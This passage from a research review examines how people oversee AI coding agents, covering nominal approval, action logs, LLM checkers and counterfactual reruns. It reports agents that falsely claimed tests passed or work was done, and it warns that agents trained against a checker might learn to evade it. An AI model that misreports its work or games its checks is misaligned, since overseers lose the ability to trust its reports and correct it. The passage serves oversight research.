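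Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that asking for approval too often burdens people, and that approval is ineffective if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge. In the study by He and colleagues, for example, the 13 participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but, as they tired, accepted plausible ones without checking.

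The research agenda *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) calls such approval "nominal". It proposes recording what the AI suggested, why, on what evidence, and who approved it. It also suggests measuring how long people take to reach an informed judgement, since a very short time may mean they didn't really check. These proposals are untested. Recording the approver's name could make things worse by shifting blame to someone who had no realistic chance to spot the problem, so the record should also include what that person saw when they approved.

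### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

An action log is harder to distort than an agent's own report, because the software around the model records each action as it happens. The log can show that an agent never ran the tests it said had passed. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, the agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files.

A log doesn't show why the agent acted. If the human edits a file at 2:10 and the agent rewrites two tests at 2:15, the edit may have been the cause, or the agent may have been about to rewrite them anyway. Some of the people Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted each entry to include a "reason", but this doesn't solve the problem if the model writes the reason, because that is still self-report.

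Logs are also too long for most people to read, but another model can compare them with the report. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find them. Of the claims the checker flagged, 91% were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect checker could teach the agents to evade it.

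Passing tests show only that the work does what the tests check. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. Tests also can't show whether the agent took account of the partner's objection or why it chose one working solution over another. If the agent wrote the tests itself, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

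A partner who approved a plan in advance can compare it with the log to see where the agent departed from it. Agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. But how far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change its code. A departure is a reason to ask why the agent changed course, but it doesn't prove the agent made a mistake. The partner can't learn the reason from the plan, because the agent may have been responding to the partner, correcting an error or just dropping its announced intention, as the game-playing agent did.

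Finding out whether the partner caused a change takes a counterfactual test, in which a reviewer reruns the agent without the partner's input and compares the results. Repeating one decision many times is more practical than repeating hours of work. The software could save the conversation and files each time the partner edits, interrupts or objects, so that a reviewer could later test that decision from the saved copy. Someone has to set this up before the work starts. Naik and colleagues' interviewees said that developers often think about transparency only after something has gone wrong, and by then there may be no saved copy to run.
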